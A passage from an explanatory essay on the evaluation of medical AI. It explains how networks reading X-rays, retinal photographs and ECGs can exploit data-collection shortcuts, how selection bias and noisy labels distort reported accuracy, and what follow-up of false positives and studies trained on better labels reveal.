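It is also less certain than it sounds that clinicians cannot identify race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that it is almost impossible, but they did not test any readers. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did well on sex, much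 worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A network trained on X-rays and their written reports, without demographic labels, produced features from which a simple model could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

So radiologists' failure at first sight has now been measured, not just assumed. But the team deliberately gave them no practice, so they were like the ophthalmologists before their lesson on male and female retinas.

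*Reading Race*, a preprint of the Gichoya study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), concludes that if a network used race to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell. They could still find out by comparing the network's error rates between groups in the records, and Gichoya's team recommends such audits. Yang's team ran one and found that the network missed disease more often in Black patients, with a wider gap between groups than the radiologists had. But an audit needs reliable disease labels, and it cannot prove that race information caused the errors. Sutariya and Petersen cite work in which such gaps tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

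### Who gets sent for an ultrasound scan

With ECGs, data collection also determines which patients researchers can study. An ECG has an ejection fraction label only if the patient had an echocardiogram. Doctors order echocardiograms for reasons such as breathlessness, a heart murmur or an abnormal ECG, so people with a weak heart and a normal-looking ECG are less likely to be in the data.

Suppose 100 people have a weak heart, and 60 of them have visible ECG changes. Doctors scan 50 of these 60 and 10 of the other 40, so the hospital's data includes 60 people with weak hearts. A network flags every ECG with visible changes and no others. It finds 50 of the 60 people in the hospital's data, a sensitivity of 83%. Among all 100 people it finds 60, so its true sensitivity is 60%.

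Selection also affects the people without the condition. Patients with a normal EF in the hospital's data had some reason for a scan, and many have other heart disease that changes their ECG. They are probably harder than healthy people to distinguish from patients with a weak heart. A network may therefore raise fewer false alarms in a screening programme than in the hospital's data, but miss more cases.

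The Mayo Clinic network missed far more cases among the Russian volunteers, though there were so few cases that chance could be part of the reason. That study could count the missed cases because the volunteers had scans whether or not a doctor suspected anything. The EAGLE trial could not show how many weak hearts the network missed, because most patients it did not flag never had a scan.

Duffy and colleagues list a similar limitation of their data, which came from routine care and so over-represent people with other illnesses and access to healthcare. Adding more patients from the same hospitals can't fix this.

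### Tests that separate anatomy from shortcuts

Researchers have several ways to check whether a network uses the body or the data collection, and each can give a false result.

The most direct test for signal from the data collection is to hide the part of the image that should matter. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with about 93,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They blanked out the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and trained networks to detect five conditions. For pneumonia, the AUC was still 0.74 with the whole rectangle missing, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only birth year, sex and the view. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions.

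Part of this may be legitimate, because fluid collects around the lungs and the heart lies between them, so masking the outline of the lungs leaves some real signs visible. But networks trained on the complete images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. Using a method that highlights influential regions, the team found that a network relied partly on pacemakers to identify enlarged hearts. In images without lungs, the highlighted areas were often at the edge of the picture, for no apparent reason.

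The same team's test on photographs of the retina shows how masking can mislead. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, using 1,345 photographs that experts had labelled. With the optic disc masked, the AUC was 0.44 or 0.58, depending on the mask. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, so the networks seemed to be using the right part of the image.

The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones, and the AUC rose to 1.00. The network was evidently responding to the size of the visible area, which normally matches the size of the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at the ratio between the disc and the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. Attention maps would not have exposed the mistake, because they would have highlighted the correct region.

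External validation can expose clues that exist at only one hospital. Sourget's networks trained on images without lungs dropped to an AUC of 0.51 to 0.63 on an American collection. However, networks trained on only the lungs also did badly there, at 0.51 to 0.67, so a drop does not prove that a network used a shortcut. A good result does not rule out a shortcut either, because hospitals can share the same clues. The AP view, for example, probably goes with severe illness in most hospitals. Duffy and colleagues note that both of their hospitals mostly used the same make and model of ultrasound machine, which could have helped their networks carry over.

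Matching, as Badgeley's team did it, can cancel the effect of a clue without anyone having to find it in the image, but it works only for variables in the records. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs*, which predicts knee replacements from X-rays, could not check for effects of equipment, manufacturer or site because its data did not include them. Matching can also remove real signal. If a disease makes patients thinner, for example, matching for weight removes part of the disease's effect on the body from the comparison.

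Researchers can test for leaks from data collection by training the same network on the same images to predict something the body cannot plausibly show, such as whether a patient eats refried beans. An AUC well above 0.5 reveals a leak, and no one has to guess the clue in advance. But the size of the leak applies only to that label. Bean eating may vary between clinics when the disease of interest does not, or the reverse, so an AUC of 0.5 for beans would not rule out a leak in a network that predicts heart attacks.

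Researchers can also edit an image and see whether the prediction changes as it should. *RoentMod* (2025) adds a disease to a real chest X-ray or removes one, and is meant to leave the rest of the image unchanged. Its developers' tests indicated that leading diagnostic networks may use shortcuts, such as treating one finding as a sign of another. But RoentMod is also a trained network, so its edits could introduce new clues.

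*SHORTKIT-ML* describes a set of tests for a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts images into. A shortcut in a foundation model's embeddings can pass into every tool that developers build on the model. But finding information in the embeddings doesn't show that a particular tool uses it. For example, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease and then measured how well its embeddings predicted race. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on outside data and barely affected diagnosis. On data from the original hospital, it made no difference.

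Finally, a hospital can run the network on new patients and measure the outcome afterwards. This exposes clues that no longer hold, such as the year of an X-ray or a scanner that the hospital has since replaced. But if the hospital still sends its sickest patients to the same scanner, that shortcut will keep working. A randomised trial like EAGLE can show that the alerts are useful to doctors, but not what the network responds to.

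These tests support some of the earlier results much better than others. By the arithmetic of the two-clinic example, a single clue such as the clinic or camera could explain Google's AUC of 0.97 for sex only if one clinic had about 97% men and the other about 97% women. Several weaker clues could add up, but UK Biobank used one camera model for everyone, and networks have also predicted sex in Singapore and Qatar. The vessels in men's and women's retinas differ measurably, which also suggests that the signal comes from the body. For low EF, a formula using five ordinary ECG measurements works fairly well, and the Mayo algorithm still performed well at four American sites.

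The AUC of 0.71 for predicting smoking from retinal photographs is less convincing, and slightly lower than the 0.73 for predicting beer drinking from knee images. Using one camera model removes the most obvious clue, but the network could still use the clinic, the date, and the patients' age and sex. The result for BMI is weaker still, and some of its attention maps followed the border of the photograph. Both labels are hard to predict and the network beat chance on both, but there is little evidence that it did so by detecting an effect of smoking or body weight on the retina.

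## When the model disagrees with a measured label

Suppose an ECG network that performs better than cardiologists and has passed the tests for shortcuts flags a patient whose ultrasound scan shows a normal ejection fraction (EF). The network may be wrong, or the scan may be wrong because EF is a noisy measurement. A third possibility is that the ECG shows a disease that has not yet weakened the heart enough to lower the EF. A study that scores the network against the scan counts the patient as a false positive in all three cases.

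### Four false alarms in five

*Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (Guo, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that works from a 15-second recording of heart sounds and a single ECG lead. Eko Health makes the stethoscope, and nine of the study's authors are affiliated with the company and hold shares in it. The FDA cleared the software in April 2024, according to Healio's *AI could assist early, rapid diagnosis of asymptomatic heart failure* (2025). The study covered 2,960 adults whose doctors had already ordered an echocardiogram, at four American health systems. An ejection fraction of 40% or less counted as low.

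The sensitivity was 77.5% and the specificity 78.3%, but the positive predictive value was only 20.3%. From these three figures we can work out how common low EF was. If p is the share of patients with a low EF, the network correctly flags 0.775p of all patients and wrongly flags 0.217(1 − p), so

0.775p / (0.775p + 0.217(1 − p)) = 0.203

This gives p = 0.067, or 6.7%. The actual proportion was 7.1% (210 of 2,960). The small difference arises because the network gave no result for the 9% of recordings with a poor signal, and low EF was more common among those patients.

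The published figures imply that the network flagged 681 patients, of whom 138 had a low EF and 543, or four in five, did not. The share of false alarms would be higher in people without symptoms, because low EF is rarer among them.

About a quarter of the 543 had an EF between 41% and 49%, just above the cut-off, compared with 7% of the patients whom the network correctly cleared. And 63% had a problem with heart rhythm or electrical conduction, such as atrial fibrillation, a pacemaker or a wide QRS complex. Some patients were in both groups, so at least 70 of the 543 were in neither.

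Many of the network's flags on patients with conduction problems look like plain errors. Left bundle branch block delays the signal to the left ventricle and is more common in people with weak hearts. The network flagged 72% of the patients who had this block but an EF above 40%. About 24% of all patients with the block and a usable recording had a low EF, compared with 29.5% of those the network flagged. A flag therefore added very little to what a doctor could infer from the block itself.

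### How wrong an ultrasound scan can be

Guo's team had two readers independently measure the EF of 194 patients. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.706, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If about 7% of these patients had a low EF, as in the whole study, the readers put roughly 4% of the 194 on opposite sides of the 40% line. Half of those, or 2%, would have a normal EF according to the first reader and a low one according to the second, which is about 50 patients in the full study. Even if the network flagged all 50, disagreement between readers would explain fewer than one in ten of the 543 false alarms.

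This calculation leaves out errors that both readers share, such as those caused by a poor ultrasound view of the ventricle. Comparing ultrasound with another kind of scan reveals some of these. *Variability in Ejection Fraction Measured By Echocardiography, Gated Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography* (Pellikka, She and colleagues, 2018) compares ultrasound with MRI in 204 patients who had both scans for a trial of heart surgery. Specialist laboratories measured the scans. The two EFs differed by 7.3 percentage points on average and were within 5 points of each other in only 43% of patients. In about a quarter of patients, the EF was 35% or less on one scan and above 35% on the other.

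The gap between the MRI and ultrasound values doesn't seem to come from a real change in the heart between scans, because the average difference was no smaller when both scans took place on the same day. The MRI value isn't necessarily the correct one, because there is no gold standard for EF. But the trial enrolled only patients with an EF of 35% or less, so many were close to the cutoff. In an ordinary clinic, fewer patients would fall on different sides of the cutoff depending on the scan.

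*Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* (Reyes-Toledo, David-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller errors. Two cardiologists in Bogotá measured the same ultrasound recordings of 63 people, some of them healthy, and the standard error of one measurement was 2.3 points. Two readings must therefore differ by more than 6.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 2.3) before chance is an unlikely explanation. Ultrasound also agreed closely with MRI. The team selected people with good images, so errors in routine practice are probably larger.

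If errors of this size follow a bell curve, about one in five patients with a measured EF of 42% has a true EF of 40% or less, but almost no patients with a measured EF of 49% do. Measurement error could therefore explain some of the false alarms in patients measured at 41% to 49%, but very few of those in patients measured at 60%.

A repeat scan can show whether the first one was wrong, but not whether the patient has early disease, because the heart still pumps normally at that stage and a second scan would find the same.

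### What happened to the false positives

Each of the three explanations implies a different future for the patient. If the network is simply wrong, the patients it flags despite a normal EF should do no worse than similar patients it clears. If the scan was wrong, the next one will probably show a low EF. If the patients have early disease, their EF should fall over months or years. The original label is part of the disagreement and cannot settle it, but a later event can if the doctors who record it don't know what the network predicted.

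Researchers usually report the results of this kind of follow-up as a hazard ratio, which is one group's rate of an event divided by another's, among people who have not yet had the event. Patients who die or leave the study count only until then, so researchers can include people followed for different lengths of time. The standard method, the Cox model, assumes that the ratio stays constant over time and can adjust for differences between the groups, such as age.

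Attia and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 4.1 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0) for later low EF among the Mayo Clinic network's false positives.

A team at Yale found almost the same result with a different network, which uses pictures of ECGs instead of the digital signal. In Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues (2022), *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction from Electrocardiographic Images*, 10,666 test patients had an EF of at least 40%, and the network flagged 2,469 of them. About 23% of these had an EF between 40% and 50%, much as in Guo's study. The team then looked at the 4,046 patients who had a later echocardiogram.

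| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a later scan | 1,125 | 2,921 |
| EF below 40% on a later scan | 264 (23.5%) | 199 (6.8%) |

The median follow-up was 3.2 years and the hazard ratio was 3.9. The ratio of the two percentages is lower, at 3.5, because it doesn't account for time. As patients in the flagged group develop a low EF, fewer remain at risk of developing one, and the hazard ratio adjusts for this.

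Adjusting for age, sex and the EF on the first scan lowered the ratio to 2.3 (1.9 to 2.8). Much of the network's apparent ability to predict new cases therefore came from information that clinics already had. Even 2.3 may be too high, because the first EF measurement is noisy. A patient whose true EF was 39% all along could have measured 42% on the first scan and 38% on the next, and would count as a new case. Doctors had also rescanned 46% of the flagged patients and 36% of the others, which suggests that the flagged patients already seemed sicker.

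The result is still hard to explain if the network was merely wrong, but it doesn't show that most false positives are early cases. More than three-quarters of the flagged patients with a later scan had not fallen below 40%.

Some flagged patients have a different heart problem from the one the network was trained to detect. Naser, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography Identifies Patients With Normal Ejection Fraction at Risk*, examined the echocardiograms of 100,586 Mayo Clinic patients. Of these patients, 7% were false positives, meaning the network flagged them but their ejection fraction (EF) was normal, at 50% or more. The scans showed some abnormality in 97% of the false positives, such as valve disease or raised pressure in the lungs. That figure is less surprising because the team looked for many kinds of abnormality in patients who had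 a reason to be scanned. But the false positives had more abnormalities than patients with a normal EF whom the network cleared, and fewer than patients with a reduced EF.

They also died at a higher rate than the cleared patients, with a hazard ratio of 1.64 over a median of 2.7 years, after adjustment for age and sex. False positives with a normal echocardiogram had about the same death rate as cleared patients with an abnormal one, so the ECG indicated some risk that the echocardiogram did not. However, many illnesses outside the heart also raise the death rate and alter the ECG, so the extra deaths do not show that these patients had early heart muscle disease.

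Two other studies excluded the borderline cases, which noise affects most. In one comparison, *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* included only patients with an EF of at least 50%. Over two years, 27.2% of those the AI flagged had a major cardiovascular event or died, compared with 11.9% of those it cleared. *Diagnostic AI and Cardiac Diseases* (Uzun Ozsahin, Ozgocmen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that detects an EF below 35% from chest X-rays. Patients it flagged despite an EF above 50% were also at high risk of a low EF later.

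### Age gaps

EF has a true value, even if it is hard to measure, so a network's estimate of it can be wrong. The label for age is almost beyond dispute, so a network that predicts 66 for a 60-year-old is wrong by six years. Researchers often keep this error under another name, such as the retinal age gap, which is the age predicted from a retinal photograph minus the person's real age. They interpret a positive gap as a sign of higher biological age, meaning that the body has aged more than is typical for the person's age.

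The retinal age gap predicts illness to some extent. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* describes a study in which each extra year of the gap was associated with a 2% higher risk of death. In *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk*, each extra year was associated with a 4% higher risk of stroke, with a confidence interval from 0% to 8%.

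In the largest recent study, *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) adapted a foundation model for retinal photographs to predict age in 71,343 UK Biobank participants, with a mean absolute error of 2.85 years. People with a larger gap between predicted and actual age went on to have higher rates of death, heart disease, stroke and dementia, after adjustment for the usual risk factors. The hazard ratios ranged from 1.03 to 1.20 per standard deviation of the gap (almost four years).

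The Mayo Clinic's network, which predicts age from ECGs, also produces gaps between predicted and actual age, and gaps of more than seven years were associated with heart disease. But its average error was 6.9 years, so gaps of about that size are common.

The main objection is that biological age has no label, so nobody can calculate how accurate an estimate of it is. The network is also trained to minimize the gap between predicted and actual age, and a network that predicted age perfectly would give everyone a gap of zero. If the gap measures ageing, a better age predictor can be a worse measure of it.

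Gaps also appear for purely statistical reasons. When a photograph doesn't fully reveal a person's age, the prediction with the smallest error lies between the best guess from the photograph and the average age in the training data. This is a form of regression to the mean. Suppose the average is 57 and the network's predictions rise only 0.8 years for each year of actual age. It will predict 47.4 for a typical 45-year-old and 66.6 for a typical 69-year-old. The younger person seems to have aged too fast and the older one too slowly, though both are typical for their age. Trofimova's team saw this pattern and corrected for it, so that the gap no longer rose or fell with age.

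Such a correction doesn't remove other causes of a gap. When the team ran its networks on photographs from a study in Rotterdam, the average gap before correction was −1.9 years. A difference in cameras or participants from those in UK Biobank is a more likely cause than people in Rotterdam aging two years more slowly. The team's five networks, trained on different parts of the data, also gave different predictions for the same Rotterdam photograph, with a standard deviation of about one year.

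In UK Biobank, women's retinas had a slightly larger gap than men's, although women live longer on average. Adjusting for height, which is related to eye size, cut the difference from 0.28 to 0.16 years, so the gap partly reflected body size.

Measures of biological age from DNA have similar problems. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* (Cheema, Boztepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeat analyses with an early DNA-based clock, trained to predict calendar age, differed by a median of 3.6 years. Developers trained later clocks on clinical signs of ageing instead of calendar age alone. One of these signs is PhenoAge, a score built from blood tests and other measurements that predict death. Each extra year of PhenoAge was associated with a 9% higher risk of death in the group used to develop it.

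According to *Genomic determinants of biological age estimated by deep learning*, the American Federation for Aging Research holds that a marker of ageing should ideally predict lifespan better than calendar age does. The retinal studies show only that the gap between predicted and calendar age slightly improves predictions based on age and other risk factors.

### Predictions made beforehand

A model's disagreement with a measured label should count as insight only if a prediction made beforehand turns out to be right. Researchers need to choose the network, outcome and comparison group before they look at what happened to the patients. They also need to compare the network with the information a clinic already has, as the Yale team did when its hazard ratio fell from 3.9 to 2.3.

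Unless researchers make a prediction in advance, almost any result can seem to confirm the network. Trofimova's team compared the retinal age gap with dozens of traits. A larger gap was associated with smoking and diabetes, as one would expect if it reflected faster ageing, but also with lower LDL cholesterol, which doctors normally regard as healthy. Cholesterol-lowering drugs may explain this, since people with larger gaps took them more often. But higher LDL would also have seemed to support the link with faster ageing.

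A study of sudden cardiac death comes closer to meeting the standard. Doctors use a low EF to decide who should get an implanted defibrillator, a device that can stop a lethal heart rhythm. A team led by Ziad Obermeyer at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a network on Swedish ECGs matched to death certificates, so it learned from deaths rather than EF. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that the patients the network flagged had a 7% annual rate of sudden cardiac death, compared with 4.6% for patients with a low EF. The groups were about the same size, at 2.2% and 1.9% of the Swedish sample, according to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026).

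More than 86% of the patients the network flagged did not have a low EF, so by EF alone those predictions would count as errors. But the deaths showed that the flagged patients were at higher risk, and the result held up in data from the United States and Taiwan that the team had not used for training.

The team also used a second network to alter a low-risk patient's ECG until the first network scored it as high-risk. One of the changes was a slight slurring in one lead, which cardiologists had not described before. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint scarring, which could cause such slurring, but the team has not confirmed this with tissue samples.

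Even in the flagged group, about 93 of every 100 patients did not die suddenly in a given year. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use the findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Obermeyer suggests using the score to decide who should have further tests.

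## Training on experts' readings compared with training on measurements and outcomes

Obermeyer's network could find high-risk patients with a normal ejection fraction because it learned from death certificates. Many medical networks learn instead from doctors' readings of the images. Researchers often call such a network the student and the doctors its teachers. The student can outperform its teachers if their mistakes differ from one another.

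### How errors cancel

Suppose 100 fundus photographs show the same early sign of disease, and an ophthalmologist grades each one. The ophthalmologist overlooks the sign in 20 of them through haste or tiredness, so the training set has 80 "diseased" labels and 20 "healthy" ones. Nothing in the photographs separates the 20 from the 80, so the network minimizes its training error by giving all 100 a disease probability of 80%. With a threshold of 50%, it correctly calls all 100 diseased, including the 20 that the ophthalmologist missed.

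This works only if there are enough similar photographs and the network doesn't memorise individual mistakes. It also fails if the mistakes depend on something visible in the photographs. For example, an ophthalmologist who thinks the sign is a harmless variation will label all 100 photographs "healthy", and the network will learn to do the same.

A panel cancels some random errors before training starts. Suppose five readers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

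10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942, or 94.2%.

Now suppose that in a tenth of cases the disease takes a form that all five readers misread, and that in the rest they make independent errors as before. The majority is now right in 0.9 × 94.2%, or 84.8%, of cases, and each reader alone is right in 72%. A student trained on enough examples can cancel the independent errors and reach 90%. It can't do better, because nearly all its training labels for the misread form were wrong.

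The panel's errors also distort the scores if researchers use its verdicts as the reference standard:

| | Truly right | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth reader with the same habits | 72% | 78.9% |
| The student | 90% | 94.8% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 84.8% |

The student gets credit for the tenth of cases that it and the panel both misread. The perfect model loses points on those cases and wherever the panel's majority made an independent error. Researchers who had only the panel's labels would choose the student.

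### Wrong digits and individual doctors

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of extracting the truth from fallible opinions to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing the true answers. Such methods rely on agreement among annotators, so they treat an error that every annotator makes as correct.

Guan's team first tested how much random error in its training labels a neural network can tolerate. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits and changed some of the training labels to randomly chosen wrong digits. Trained on correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of new digits. It misread 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

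The last result is possible because the errors were spread over nine wrong digits. A handwritten 4 kept its correct label 20% of the time and got each wrong label about 9% of the time, so the correct label was still the most common. If the wrong label for a 4 had always been 9, the network would have learned to read 4 as 9. Even when errors are random, they make labels much less useful. The team estimated that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong, are only about as useful as 1,000 correct ones.

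Medical tasks usually leave less room for wrong labels. Yes-or-no labels hold no information when half of them are wrong at random. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* reports that networks for classifying tissue slides could compensate for about 10% wrong labels in a yes-or-no task and about 20% in tasks with more categories, but their performance fell above those levels.

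Guan's team then studied doctors who grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Different experts gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and an expert regrading the same photograph later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors who disagree with themselves this often must make many errors that other doctors don't share, and a model trained on their grades can average those errors out.

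Networks were usually trained on the average of the doctors' opinions about each photograph. Guan's network instead had 31 outputs, one for each of 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others together. It predicted the grade each doctor would give a photograph, even one the doctor had never seen, and the team averaged the predictions. Another version also learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. Of two equally accurate doctors, the one whose errors differed more from those of the others tended to get more weight.

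Compared with a network trained on average opinions, the 31 outputs reduced the error from 23.83% to 21.86%, and the weights reduced it further to 20.58%. Three retina specialists set the reference standard, discussing each disagreement until they reached a consensus. The team had removed the specialists' own grades from the training data, so the network wasn't simply imitating them. But the specialists worked from the same photographs, and any sign that eye doctors in general misread would be wrong in both the training and the test labels. The result shows that there are better ways to combine doctors' opinions than averaging them, but not that the network surpassed those doctors in recognizing the disease.

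### When a panel is the judge

Studies that compare networks with doctors often use a panel as the reference standard. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, for example, a network and practising radiologists read 420 chest X-rays and were scored against the majority vote of three specialists. If a rib hides a nodule so well that no radiologist can see it on the X-ray, all three specialists vote "no nodule", and any answer that agrees with theirs is marked correct.

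*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how disagreement within a panel affects scores. The study used 500 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, each read by five radiologists whose majority verdict was the reference standard. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays, and the researchers also ran general-purpose AI models on them, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which both now have newer versions.

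If a new radiologist's opinions follow the same pattern as the panel's, the expected accuracy is the share of the panel that voted with the majority. For an X-ray that split the panel three to two, that is 60%, no matter how good the radiologist is. The researchers therefore sorted the X-rays by how the panel had voted. This table shows the accuracy for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

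| Panel's vote | X-rays | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models were far worse than the radiologists at spotting devices, but the gap nearly disappeared on the X-rays the panel disagreed about. A test made up of such X-rays could not distinguish an expert from a weak model.

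The panel split three to two on whether the heart was enlarged in 142 X-rays, split four to one in 196, and was unanimous in 162. The expected accuracy is therefore (142 × 0.6 + 196 × 0.8 + 162)/500, or 81%, which matches the three radiologists' accuracy. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, Gemini 3 was close to the radiologists, with 0.66 against 0.68. On the unanimous X-rays it scored 0.35 and they scored 0.70, though only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

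Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and giving most weight to cases on which the panel agreed. This reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. When all five radiologists overlook the same nodule, their vote is unanimous, and a network that finds the nodule is marked wrong on a case whose label is supposedly among the most reliable.

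A model can also beat individual doctors on this kind of test without having learned more about the disease than they have. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would see fluid on a certain X-ray. A panel of five chosen at random will have a majority for fluid 68% of the time, so a model that always gives the more common opinion will match the panel 68% of the time. A sixth radiologist, who has a 60% chance of seeing fluid, will match it only 54% of the time. A model trained on many radiologists' readings learns the common opinion, so it has this advantage whether or not that opinion is correct.

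Another approach abandons the single reference standard. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven physicians give diagnoses for 360 written dialogues between a patient and a doctor. They divided a model's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. A value above 1 means the model agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other, and the best models reached about 1. The measure doesn't penalise a model for disagreements that are normal among physicians, but it can't reveal an error that they all make. In half of the dialogues, the person playing the patient knew which disease the scenario called for, and the team could have used that disease as a hard label.

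### Labels from a better instrument

In diabetic macular oedema, fluid from damaged vessels makes the centre of the retina swell, which can cause sight loss. Doctors diagnose it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan that shows how thick the retina is. Screening programmes usually have only flat fundus photographs, so their graders look for hard exudates, deposits that often accompany the swelling. This sign is unreliable: in one study, only 42% of patients with exudates had swelling on the scan, and in another, a third of the eyes with swelling had no such features in the photograph.

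In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 6,039 fundus photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. The labels came from OCT scans of the same eyes. Two doctors measured the thickness at the centre of the retina on each scan, and an eye counted as swollen at 250 micrometres or more. Three American retina specialists judged 1,033 other photographs from the hospital without seeing the scans. A second test compared the network with certified EyePACS graders on 990 American photographs.

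| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok: network | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Bangkok: specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% | 36–38% |
| United States: network | 57% | 91% | 35% |
| United States: graders | 55% | 79% | 18% |

Of every 1,000 Bangkok photographs, 272 were of swollen eyes. The network would detect about 231 of them and raise 146 false alarms. A specialist with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 45% would detect 228 and raise 400 false alarms.

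In the preprint, which has the same title, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on the 948 photographs that all three specialists could grade. The results barely changed, so the gap isn't explained by the specialists having skipped photographs they considered ungradable. The specialists may also have preferred a false alarm to a missed case, but this doesn't explain the gap either, because the network's sensitivity rose to 96% when the team set its threshold to match the specialists' specificity.

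A network trained only on a circle around the fovea, with a radius of one optic disc diameter, did about as well as one trained on the whole photograph. This suggests that it used the part of the retina where the swelling is. Performance was lower in the American test, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because the American scans came from another machine and the team defined swelling differently.

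The network outperformed specialists who judged the same eyes from fundus photographs, which are poorer images than the scans. It didn't outperform the doctors who measured the scans, whose measurements it was trained on. The specialists had never trained on thousands of photographs labelled with the scan results, just as the ophthalmologists had never practised telling male eyes from female ones. The study therefore shows that fundus photographs contain information about swelling that specialists miss. *Deep Learning Prediction of Retinal Thickness from Near-Infrared Fundus Photography* (Ebrahimi, Dadzie and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with a different kind of photograph.

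*Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) compared two networks trained on chest X-rays with labels from different sources. One was trained on American X-rays, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The other was trained on Korean X-rays that radiologists had labelled with the help of CT scans, which show nodules that ribs can hide on an X-ray. On X-rays from another Korean hospital, also with CT-based labels, the network trained on report labels had an AUC of 0.71 and the one trained on CT-based labels had 0.88. On a small Vietnamese set that radiologists had labelled from the X-rays alone, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.78. The network trained on report labels did better only on X-rays from its own collection, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.63.

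Each network therefore did best on its own kind of label, as expected from the arithmetic of the panel. But the networks also learned from different patients and machines, and the CT-labelled test came from the same country as the CT-labelled training data. Kim's team did not test radiologists on these X-rays, so the study suggests that better labels make a better network but doesn't show whether either network could beat a radiologist.

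Labels can also come from patients. An American team trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported in the X-rayed knee, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. They compared its predictions with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a five-step scale radiologists use to rate arthritis severity from X-rays. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations.

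The network's score had an R-squared of 0.16 for pain, compared with 0.10 for the grade. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 among patients with the same network score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%. One interpretation is that Black patients' knees have painful damage that the grade doesn't record.

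The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection in which Hill's network detected signs of whether patients avoid refried beans. The pain network could also have recognised patients' race and used it to predict pain, which would shrink the gap without any new information about the knee. The team found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and income groups, and that it had not learned a clue specific to one clinic. Race therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

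The radiologists in this study were grading arthritis, not predicting pain. It is fair to conclude that their grade leaves out something in the X-ray related to pain, but not that the network is better at their job. The network was also trained on the radiologists' ratings of 19 features of the knee, so it learned from both pain labels and expert readings.

### Taught by readers, scored on biopsies and deaths

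Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, scored dermatologists and a network they had trained against biopsies, in which a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. The team used 804 photographs of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles, each judged by an average of 21 German dermatologists.

The dermatologists' majority vote was right for 527 lesions, or 66%. If 21 readers were each right only 54% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would do about that well. Dermatologists in other studies were right considerably more than 54% of the time, although these lesions were unusually hard, since all had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. More likely, many readers made the same errors, because a melanoma that looks like a mole probably looks like one to most dermatologists.

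The team trained one network on the majority's verdicts and another of the same type on the biopsy results, then tested both on 384 of the lesions, none of which appeared in the training images.

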